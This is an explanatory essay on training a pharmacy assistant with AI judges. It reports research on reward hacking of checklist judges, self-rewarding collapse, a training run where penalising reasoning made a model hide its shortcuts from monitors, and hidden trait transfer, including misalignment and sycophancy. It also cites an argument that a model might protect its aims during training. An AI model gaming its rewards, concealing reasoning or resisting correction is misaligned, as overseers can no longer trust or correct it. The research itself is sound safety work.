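When there are only a few replies to choose from, picking the one the judge scores highest mostly replaces mediocre replies with good ones. With more than about eight, the judge's score keeps rising, but the picks are mostly bad replies replacing good ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect, called over-optimisation, in 2022, using a second, "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), they found that training against a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowers the gold model's score.

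Reinforcement learning has the same effect, even though no one explicitly picks replies. The RLHF objective includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model. The best possible student under this objective multiplies the odds of a reply by $e^{g/\beta}$ if the reply scores $g$ points above the alternatives. If bad replies have this advantage and start at 2% of the total, their share rises to 13% when $g = 2\beta$, 53% when $g = 4\beta$ and 89% when $g = 6\beta$.

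*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score}=\text{true quality}+\text{bias}+\text{noise}$$

Over-optimisation occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls. This can happen even if nobody directs the training at the flaw. In an experiment in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser learned to copy certain keywords that the judge responded to, because this was an easier way to score than being precise.

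### Weak and strong judges of medical answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured over-optimisation with language-model judges. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts, each with its own checklist. One run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as Gunjal and colleagues had for their medical rewards. The other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and costs more to run. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the Qwen model during training, but those grades did not affect the training.

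Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met but that all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% | 92% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Student's HealthBench score | Peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of its gain | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

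Although the agreement rate was 83%, 39% of the new credits were already wrong at the first measurement. The agreement rate averages over every criterion, including the many easy ones, whereas training concentrates on those for which the student can newly get credit. Across the medical and science runs, the weaker judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the stronger one. Students with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge just as much.

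The kinds of mistakes the judges made hardly changed during training. They credited partly met criteria, inferred statements the answer never made, or accepted something on roughly the right topic. The pharmacy could therefore learn a lot from reading wrongly credited replies early in a run, since later ones will probably show similar mistakes.

Even a strong judge can't penalise a fault that the checklist leaves out. The three-model panel preferred the student trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model on 86% of prompts when it used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when it compared the answers without one. On a seven-point scale, training had improved completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% covered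 avoiding faults or getting the facts right. HealthBench's criteria also favour including things, so the rising score in the table is weaker evidence of quality than it looks.

These results come from one training run per judge, and the AI models on the reference panel may share the judges' blind spots. But these limitations don't easily explain why the same three models judged differently with a checklist than without one. The pharmacy should occasionally have its pharmacists compare old and new replies without the checklist.

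*RubricArmor* fixes faulty checklists before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the checklist keeps changing. This may stop a student from learning to satisfy one particular wording, but it doesn't add criteria that were missing from the original checklist.

### Habits that come with good answers

Training can also reinforce a habit that the judge doesn't favour. Suppose the pharmacy's student writes some careful replies and some careless ones, and happens to recommend one brand of ibuprofen mainly in the careful ones. The judge prefers careful replies, so most of the winning replies name the brand. The preference labels record only which reply won, so a reward model trained on them may learn to reward naming the brand as well as being careful.

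In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model with a habit of this kind. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use the word "AI" in a little under half of its answers to prompts containing "can you". The answers that used "AI" were also better than the rest. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

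| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Only the winner used "AI" in 41.2% of pairs, only the loser in 0.12% |
| Reward model | Scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of otherwise similar pairs |
| Trained student | Share of answers using "AI" rose from 19% to 100% |

When GPT-4.1 judged pairs of answers with similar content, it chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. Human labellers did so nearly as often, so using them instead of GPT-4.1 wouldn't have helped.

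The reward model scored answers with "AI" only modestly higher, at 5.84 on average compared with 5.23 for similar answers without it. But if we assume a $\beta$ of 0.1, this 0.61-point gap is enough for the optimal student to multiply the odds of using the word by $e^{6.1}$, or about 450, which raises the share of answers containing it from 19% to 99%.

Using an independent reward model didn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four, all of which preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers still raised the share that used the word, because answers with the word were better. When the researchers weakened the link between the word and quality, choosing the best of 16 still raised the share from 11% to 33%. When they made answers with and without the word equally good, the share didn't rise. A reward model picked up the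 bias even when only 5% of its training pairs had the word only in the preferred answer.

The known remedies limit how much quality improves. Two reward models designed to resist irrelevant features kept the share of answers with "AI" to 59% and 67%, but their students won only 64% and 70% of comparisons with the starting model. A third design let the share reach 100%, and its student won more than 90%. Collecting new labels from the improved student and retraining the reward model suppressed the habit by the fifth round, but quality also improved more slowly.

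The mechanism doesn't require a plan, though the term "tampering" suggests one. Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked the word in their experiments to quality, and they say it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training. I think weak links are likely to be common, since a model's better answers probably share a tone and certain phrases. The experiments also covered nine other biases, including brand promotion and self-preservation, and all nine grew.

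A known habit is easy to correct. Before training, the pharmacy can delete the brand name from the winning replies or add it to the losing ones. To find an unknown habit, it could simply count how often each word appears only in winners and only in losers, which would have exposed "AI".

### Models that train on their own verdicts

So far, the judge has stayed the same while the student changed. In self-rewarding designs, the source of the reward changes too.

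The simplest version rewards a model for agreeing with itself. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model write 32 solutions to each problem. They treated the most common final answer as correct and rewarded every solution that reached it. On two of three training sets, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked about as high as that of a model trained with the true answers.

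On the third, harder set, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, just as the reward jumped. The student had learned to write near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Under its training rule, 32 identical answers all earn the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes the same behavior, in which a model puts a wrong but consistent answer in the final-answer box. Collapse isn't inevitable. In the small networks studied in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), many runs ended with full reward and accuracy no better than chance, but the most confident plain model kept its accuracy well above chance.

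With a separate judge, the student can raise its reward only by writing answers that the judge scores more highly. A model that grades itself against a checklist has an even easier way, because the student and the judge share weights and training can also make the judge more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that ordinary training doesn't favour better answers over easier grading. Without a safeguard, the model in its experiment drifted towards answering "yes" to every criterion, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points over 400 steps.

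Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used safety prompts to test how accurate a self-grading model needs to be in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. Llama 3.1 8B wrote answers, judged them and trained on its own preferences for three rounds. The researchers treated GPT-5's verdicts as correct. At the start, GPT-5 rated 89.9% of the answers good and agreed with 84.8% of Llama's verdicts. To see the effect of a worse judge, they randomly reversed some of Llama's correct verdicts.

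| Model's initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in good answers after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (unaltered) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 76.3% | −6.1 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

Correcting some of the wrong verdicts instead gave an improvement of 5.7 points.

Most of the damage came from letting the judge change. In a second set of runs, Zhu and colleagues kept the judge fixed at its starting version. At 72.1% agreement, the first update was the same in both sets of runs, and the model lost about half a point. By the third round, the self-grading model had lost another 12.8 points, while the model with the fixed judge had lost only another 0.1.

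A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, failed even without added errors. Its verdicts matched GPT-5's 71.8% of the time, and its share of good answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. Halving the part of each update that would shift the model's verdicts raised the final share to 84.4%, still below the initial 88.6%.

The pharmacy shouldn't treat 85% as a pass mark, because the threshold differed between the two Llama models and the added errors were random, whereas a real judge tends to repeat its mistakes. A fixed judge is the safer default and costs nothing extra.

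A model's collapse during training isn't always the judge's fault. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a model's success rate on programming problems rose from 25% to 81% in 50 training steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that the training process alone can ruin a model even when the reward is sound. A pharmacy whose student model suddenly gets worse should check the learning rate and other training settings before it buys a new judge.

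### Replacing human data and adding to it

The narrowing known as model collapse can happen by chance alone, without a judge. For example, the pharmacy might start with 1,000 human-written replies, three of them about pregnancy. A student model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new replies, which replace the old ones as training data for the next student.

The new set will contain about three replies on pregnancy, but it may contain one, six or none. If it contains none, later students can't recover the topic from the data. The chance that the topic has disappeared is 5% after one round, 39% after five and 60% after ten.

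If the pharmacy adds the new replies to the old ones, the three human replies are always there. Each new batch also makes up a smaller part of the total, so chance has less and less influence. Let $p$ be the topic's share and $n$ the number of replies in a batch. After $t$ rounds, the variance of the share is roughly

$$t\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\ \text{(replacing)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left(\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\dots+\frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right)\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\ \text{(adding)}$$

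The sum in brackets never exceeds 0.65, regardless of the number of rounds. After ten rounds of replacing, the typical drift is 0.55 percentage points, which is more than the topic's 0.3% share. With adding, the typical drift stays below 0.14 points.

ALMA took the safer approach of adding each round's new data to the old data instead of replacing it, but this protects only against random errors, not ones the judge repeats. A judge that discards sound replies about paracetamol will do so in every round. The human replies also become a smaller share of the data, falling to one-eleventh after ten rounds if each round adds as many replies as the original human set. The pharmacy could give the human replies extra weight.

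### Penalties on written reasoning

When a reasoning model openly discusses taking a shortcut, such as satisfying a test without doing the task, developers may be tempted to penalise the discussion. Google did this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model, because a penalty for shortcuts covered the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026) gives the details of the run. The report accompanies *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which announced Google's safety work on the new model in October.

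According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The 61% would be misleading on its own, as a rough calculation shows. If the signs track the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, with silent ones rising from 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones falling only from 89 to 80. Someone who monitored the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

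In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since a shortcut that earns reward can become more common with or without the penalty.

The pharmacy avoids this problem by hiding the reasoning from its judge. If people who read the reasoning find that the student has misunderstood the dosing rule, they should correct the rule, the examples or the judge.

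### Can a model train itself to keep a rule?

Two writers who commented on deliberative alignment drew opposite lessons from its use of a model's own judgement. Scott Alexander, in *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, calls the circularity "spooky" but not as nonsensical as it sounds. Alexander's example is the occultist Aleister Crowley, who wanted to stop saying "I" and cut himself with a razor whenever he slipped. He soon became very good at avoiding the word. The argument has three premises:

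1. Anyone who can tell when they have broken a rule can train themselves to keep it.
2. A model that does well on college-level mathematics tests can understand a written rule.
3. What the model lacks is the habit of applying the rule, and training can instil a habit.

It follows that a model can train itself to keep a rule it already understands.

The second premise understates the difficulty of the task. Crowley had to notice one word, but the pharmacy's judge has to notice that a referral is missing, and a model can understand a rule and still overlook a breach. There is a more serious objection to the first premise. The razor changed what Crowley said without changing what he took "I" to mean. But when the same weights both answer and judge, each round of training can change the model's reading of the rule as well as its behaviour.

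A developer can freeze the judge before training starts, as a defender of Alexander might suggest. In Zhu and colleagues' results, this almost stopped the decline at 72.1% agreement. But a frozen judge keeps its original faults, and the student can learn to exploit them, as the Qwen student did with GPT-4o-mini.

Zvi Mowshowitz's case against the loop, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, also proceeds in steps:

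1. During training, the model interprets the rules and grades the outputs, and no person corrects it.
2. If the starting model or the setup is wrong, training will therefore "crystalize and expand" the mistake.
3. People check the results only afterwards, and they can catch only the faults that they are able to recognise.
4. Those are roughly the faults that other methods already caught.

Mowshowitz concludes that the method is a good way to stop a well-meaning model from making mistakes within a written set of rules, but would be frightening as the main plan for aligning more capable models. A model whose aims were wrong would only get better at pursuing them. It might also realize it was in training and act to protect its existing aims.

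The best reply to Mowshowitz is that loops don't always reinforce mistakes. In the unaltered run by Zhu and colleagues, the model's verdicts differed from GPT-5's 15% of the time at first and 9% after three rounds. The model had no outside help, so the loop must have removed some of the errors. Errors in different directions can cancel out this way, as they do in human labels, but not errors that all go in the same direction, such as the labels' bias towards the word "AI".

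Human checks can also reveal more than the third premise allows. People can plant faults to see whether the judge finds them, or test the student on situations far from its training. Still, GPT-5's verdicts could never have exposed a mistake that GPT-5 shares, and people can't expose mistakes they share either.

Alexander's argument is more convincing for the pharmacy's rule, provided that the judge is fixed and pharmacists check it. A pharmacist can see from the text whether a reply gives a personal dose without a referral. Mowshowitz's worry is more convincing for a rule such as "don't deceive the user", because a successful deception looks just like an honest answer.

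### Signs to monitor during training

The clearest warning is a judge's score that rises while the score on the human check set stays flat. To detect this, the pharmacy needs freshly labelled replies from the current version of the student at regular intervals. With only 200 labels at each check, a doubling of unsafe replies from 5% to 10% would be barely distinguishable from chance.

A second judge can fill the gaps between human checks. In *Rubric Dropout*, a stronger judge from another model family grades the student's answers every 20 steps, alongside the training judge, which supplies the reward. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the difference can't be explained by the training judge being too generous by a constant amount. The researchers also track how many criteria the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. Neither measure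 will show a mistake that both judges make.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The judge's score rises but the pharmacists' score doesn't | Over-optimisation |
| The judge passes almost every reply on almost every criterion | A self-grading model has become lenient |
| Different questions get nearly the same answer | The student has found an answer that always scores well |
| Replies grow longer, repeat themselves or hit the length limit | The judge is rewarding padding or repetition |
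| One phrase or brand name spreads | The habit came with good replies in the preference data |
| The reasoning mentions fewer shortcuts but the answers contain as many | Training has put pressure on the reasoning |

A program should measure length, repetition and distance from the reference model at every step, because people may react too late. In *Stop Summation* (2025), the first unusual readings came at step 361 of a run, when the student began earning rewards for long, repetitive answers marked as correct, and training had collapsed by step 365. Shafayat and colleagues also saw distance from the original model jump sharply when accuracy began to fall.

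*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a measure that uses no judge. The student answers test prompts with the checklist in its instructions, and the researchers calculate how probable it finds those answers with and without the checklist. Averaged over all tokens, the measure is

$$\Delta=\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x,\text{checklist})$$

$\Delta$ rises towards zero as the student learns to answer as if it had the checklist. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of training, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop early. Measuring $\Delta$ takes little compute, but it shows only how well the student has absorbed the checklist, so it can't reveal what the checklist omits.

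When a warning appears, the pharmacy should stop the run and return to the saved version that the pharmacists rated highest. It may then need to repair the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, several rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions brought no lasting gain, but making the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact matches with the reference scores from 46% at the start to 52%.

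The same experiment also shows how a check set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Tuning had fitted the judge to ten calibration cases rather than to human judgement in general. If the pharmacy keeps using one set of labels to repair its judge and choose between versions of its student, good results on that set will gradually come to mean little. It should keep a second set that nobody looks at until the final version is ready.

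## Testing for traits passed on through generated data and scores

Counting words can reveal a brand name spreading through a student model's replies, but a student can also pick up a trait from training data in which neither people nor models can find any sign of it. Researchers call this subliminal learning. It weakens a common safeguard for synthetic data, filtering out bad examples, because a filter can only remove what it can detect.

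### Owls in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) began with two copies of one model. They told the first copy, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. A program discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format. The researchers then trained the second copy, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls much more often than before training.

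Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, in tests with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, student models named their teacher model's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

Harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student in this way. Students trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another experiment, a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on maths problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning, but the student trained on them still became misaligned.

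Cloud and colleagues checked whether their filters had missed something. They asked models to classify the data, gave the data to a model as examples in its prompt, and read many of the lists themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. Lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The 2026 *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, gives the condition as "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

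Suppose the pharmacy has an old version of its assistant that gives out personal doses too freely. If that version writes training replies about opening hours and deliveries, a new student from the same base model might still become freer with doses, even though the replies never mention them. Nobody has tested this for medical advice.

### Why the same starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues prove that one sufficiently small training step on any output from the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, provided that both started from the same weights. A simplified version shows why. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change $\Delta$, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some input change with its weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce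 the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. Multiplying this by $\Delta$ shows whether the step goes in the teacher's direction:

$$\Delta^{\top}\bigl(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\bigr)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the student had started from different weights, its matrix would differ from the teacher's and the product could be positive or negative.

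This argument covers one small step and a teacher whose weights have changed. The owl-loving teacher had the same weights as its student and differed only in its prompt. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, analyse that case. If the teacher wrote its answers under the prompt $s^*$, the average loss of the same model under another prompt $s$ is

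$$\text{a constant}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_0(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x,s)\bigr)$$

averaged over the questions $x$. The loss is lowest when $s=s^*$, so no other prompt fits enough unfiltered data better than the one about owls. Deliberative alignment relies on the same principle, except that its training answers are about the deleted rules, while the numbers have nothing to do with owls.

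Neither argument predicts how strongly a student will show the trait after thousands of training steps.

### Does the effect depend on LoRA?

A pharmacy with a small budget would probably fine-tune its model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ sets the size of this adapter, and $\alpha$ scales its effect. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, while the full matrix has about 16.8 million.

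In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists per animal. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, and both weakened at higher and lower ranks. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the effect disappeared.

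The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student was trained on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 98% of answers under that prompt but only 1% under Qwen's default prompt. The untrained model's rate was 9%. In students trained with the default prompt, switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

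The original results on commercial models can't settle the dispute. The effect was strong and consistent in GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the service uses LoRA, those results are compatible with the claim by Nief and colleagues, who acknowledge that they could study only open models.

Two later papers give better evidence. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank, although small adapters need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the rise and fall disappeared. The smallest adapters passed on the preference most strongly, and the effect declined steadily as the rank increased.

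The amount of data also mattered. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, students picked up the preference strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. These figures describe a bad case more than a typical one, because the researchers report each student at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference.

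*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) also found the effect under full fine-tuning, in a model with 160 million parameters. The study tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
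|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can transfer between models that don't share a base model, but the effect is far stronger when they do. The models tested were small and had no instruction training, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

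The title of the paper by Nief and colleagues is therefore too strong. Their finding about matching prompts still stands, and it affects how a developer should test a student. LoRA doesn't keep hidden traits out, because a small adapter trained on a lot of generated text is close to the worst case in the experiments by Feng and colleagues. Penalties that keep the student close to its starting point also strengthened the effect in most of their tests, so a developer can't rely on those either.

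### Traits in preference pairs

A judge that only picks winners writes nothing that the student reads. In March 2026, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether it can still pass on a preference. A neutral student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five number lists for each prompt. A second copy of the model acted as the judge. For each list $c$, the researchers compared how probable the judge found it with and without an instruction to love cats:

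$$\Delta s(c)=\log p(c\mid \text{loves cats})-\log p(c\mid \text{neutral})$$

The researchers labelled the list with the highest $\Delta s$ the winner and the list with the lowest the loser. They trained another student with the labels swapped to check that the direction of the labels mattered. They then asked both students multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal and compared each student's probability of answering "cat" with that of a control student.

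| Training on the judge's labels | Change with normal labels | Change with swapped labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on winners only | +0.90 | −0.32 | 1.22 |
| DPO on pairs | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | +2.13 | −4.44 | 6.57 |

With swapped labels, fine-tuning used the responses the judge had rejected. When a teacher with a preference for cats generated the numbers itself, the preference for cats rose by 6.52, so DPO on the judge's labels had nearly as large an effect. DPO with normal labels raised the preference for lions by 9.51, while the effect was weakest for pandas.

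The judge in Magistrali and colleagues' experiment can pass on up to about 4.3 bits per pair, rather than the one bit they describe, because it chooses both a winner and a loser from five lists, which allows 20 combinations. Their scoring rule also subtracts everything the biased and neutral judges agree on, whereas an ordinary judge's labels would mostly reflect answer quality, with any hidden preference mixed in.

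Selecting from existing data can pass on a trait even to an unrelated model. In September 2026, Hu and colleagues used a method called logit-linear selection, which scores each existing preference pair by

$$w=\Delta s(\text{winner})-\Delta s(\text{loser})$$

with an instruction to be sycophantic, or evil, in place of the one about cats. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 740,000 ordinary pairs, and the researchers kept 25,000 with the highest scores, adjusted for length. DPO on these pairs increased the targeted trait in the OLMo model and in four unrelated models, compared with training on a random selection. The pairs contain ordinary language, so a slight tilt in their meaning may affect any model, whereas the patterns in number lists are mostly specific to one.

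Something similar happened by accident in the training of OLMo 3, an open model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version abandoned a correct answer 12% of the time when the user objected. After DPO, it did so 32% of the time. Only 11 of about 260,000 training pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in.

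The cause was mostly the choice of teachers. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the winner and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B the loser. The larger model gave in 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels produced 0.6%. Across 15 combinations of teachers, Blank and colleagues could largely predict the student's rate from

$$\ln\frac{\text{rate of the model that wrote the winners}}{\text{rate of the model that wrote the losers}}$$

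which explained 76% of the variation. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples barely helped, because the signal was spread thinly across the data. Fine-tuning on the winners alone caused less than half the increase that DPO did. This is a warning for the pharmacy, whose customers may insist that two more tablets can't hurt.

### Traits in a judge's scores

In reinforcement learning, the student trains on its own answers and receives only a score for each. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) tested whether these scores can pass on hidden traits. The students, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. Each student's judge was its own base model, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. Training used GRPO, which compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt.

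Students change during training for many reasons, so each run had a twin. One judge loved elephants, for example, and its twin's judge loved tigers. Let $B$ be the log of how much more probable the student finds "elephant" than "tiger" as its favourite. The measure of transfer is

$$S=\tfrac12\bigl(\Delta B_{\text{elephant judge}}-\Delta B_{\text{tiger judge}}\bigr)$$

so changes that both runs share cancel out. Two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals made 48 designs. Kim and Choi excluded two because the student wrote too few valid lists, and ran 8 to 28 pairs of runs for each of the others.

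They established transfer in 17 designs, but the effects were small. At a typical $S$ of 0.035, the ratio of the two names' probabilities differed by 7% between the twin runs. The differences ranged from about 2% to 18%.

For a trait to reach the student's answers, four things have to happen.

| Stage | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emission | The judge's preference affects its scores | Found in 45 of 46 designs |
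| Absorption | The judge favours lists that also shift the student's preference when they become more likely | Varied widely, and partly predicted transfer |
| Transfer | The shifts add up during training | Established in 17 designs |
| Behaviour | The student's written answers change | Signs of change in 2 of 12 designs tested, neither reliable after correction for multiple tests |

The judges' preferences appeared in odd places. With invented words, judges favoured those that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, the mention of an animal made them favour larger or smaller ones. Whether this affects the student depends on absorption. For the first training step,

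$$\Delta S\approx\eta\sum_c d(c)\,k(c)$$

where $d(c)$ is half the difference between the two judges' standardized scores for list $c$, and $k(c)$ shows how far making that list more likely also shifts the student towards the first animal. If $d$ and $k$ are unrelated, the sum is close to zero however strong the judge's preference is.

Kim and Choi's experiment on two designs supports this account. When they gave both students the average of the two judges' scores, the students changed as much as before, but the transfer disappeared.

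No design showed detectable transfer when the judges came from the other model family. Those judges' preferences also affected their scores, but they favoured different lists. Larger judges, with 8 billion parameters, had no detectable effect in 16 further combinations, even when they came from the student's own family. The experiment was noisy, so failing to detect an effect doesn't prove safety, but the same-model effect was clearly stronger overall.

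Kim and Choi then used judges told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. Six of twelve designs showed transfer at the end of training, but in two of them the student moved away from the judge's trait. In some designs, the student described its own manner as ruder or harsher than before. The choices implied by its probabilities shifted by at most one percentage point.

For the pharmacy, the main limitation is the form of the score. These judges scored each list by the probability they assigned to it rather than grading it against a rule, and that probability carries more detail than a yes or no on a checklist. Coarser scores may not block the effect, since replacing the probabilities with a ranking made no detectable difference in two designs. Nobody has shown the effect with a checklist judge, and a judge that overlooks missing referrals is a much larger danger.

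### Recording where each example came from

If a filter can't find a trait, the data's origin is the next best evidence. The *Nature* paper recommends that safety evaluations examine the origins of models and training data as well as behaviour. For each preference pair, the pharmacy could record the following.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The models that wrote the winner and the loser, with their versions and base models | The difference between two teachers can pass on a trait |
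| The full prompt each writer had, including parts deleted before training | A deleted instruction can still shape the student |
| The judge's version, base model and prompt | Scores and labels can carry a preference |
| The rule for keeping or dropping the pair | Selection can add a trait to data that a person wrote |

If a teacher turns out to be faulty, the pharmacy can remove everything that teacher wrote or graded and retrain the student from a clean checkpoint. The records are also useful before training. Suppose model A wrote 60% of the winning replies and gives in to mistaken customers 30% of the time, while model B wrote the rest and gives in 10% of the time. The weighted average rate for the winners is 22%. If the model that wrote the losing replies gives in only 2% of the time, the log-ratio from Blank and colleagues is $\ln(22/2)=2.4$, which suggests that DPO will make the student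 give in more often. If that model instead gave in about 22% of the time, the log-ratio would be close to zero.

Such a calculation works only for traits that somebody has thought to measure. The records will also have gaps if the pharmacy starts with an open model whose developer didn't say which models wrote its training data.

### Changing the base model

Using a teacher or judge built on a different base model from the student's is the best precaution against patterns that only closely related models share. It also helps with self-preference and shared errors, as long as the new judge's mistakes differ from the student's.

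Using a model with a different product name isn't enough to prevent transfer, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o show. Changing the base model also gives little protection when the trait is in the meaning of the text. Replies from Qwen models made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, and the pairs Hu and colleagues selected affected four unrelated students. Feng and colleagues describe cases in which a teacher's preference survived filtering of ordinary answers and reached other models. Later investigation found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, which people and AI judges could often identify.

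### Training two students under two judges

To find out what a judge adds, the pharmacy can train two copies of its student that differ only in the judge. Suppose the starting model recommends the chain's own brand in 6% of replies. After training, the figure is 14% under judge A and 9% under judge B, so the increases are 8 and 3 points. Half their sum and half their difference give

$$\text{shared change}=\frac{8+3}{2}=5.5\qquad\text{difference due to the judge}=\frac{8-3}{2}=2.5$$

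A single run under judge A would show an 8-point increase but not how much of it depended on that judge. The pharmacy could run the same test with one judge and two versions of that judge's prompt to see whether a sentence about the brand affects the student.

One pair of runs isn't enough, because chance can easily produce a difference of this size. Even if every pair differs in the same direction, a two-sided test needs at least six pairs to reach the usual 5% significance level. The two runs in each pair should use the same starting weights and prompts. The full test therefore requires training at least twelve students, which may be affordable for a small adapter.

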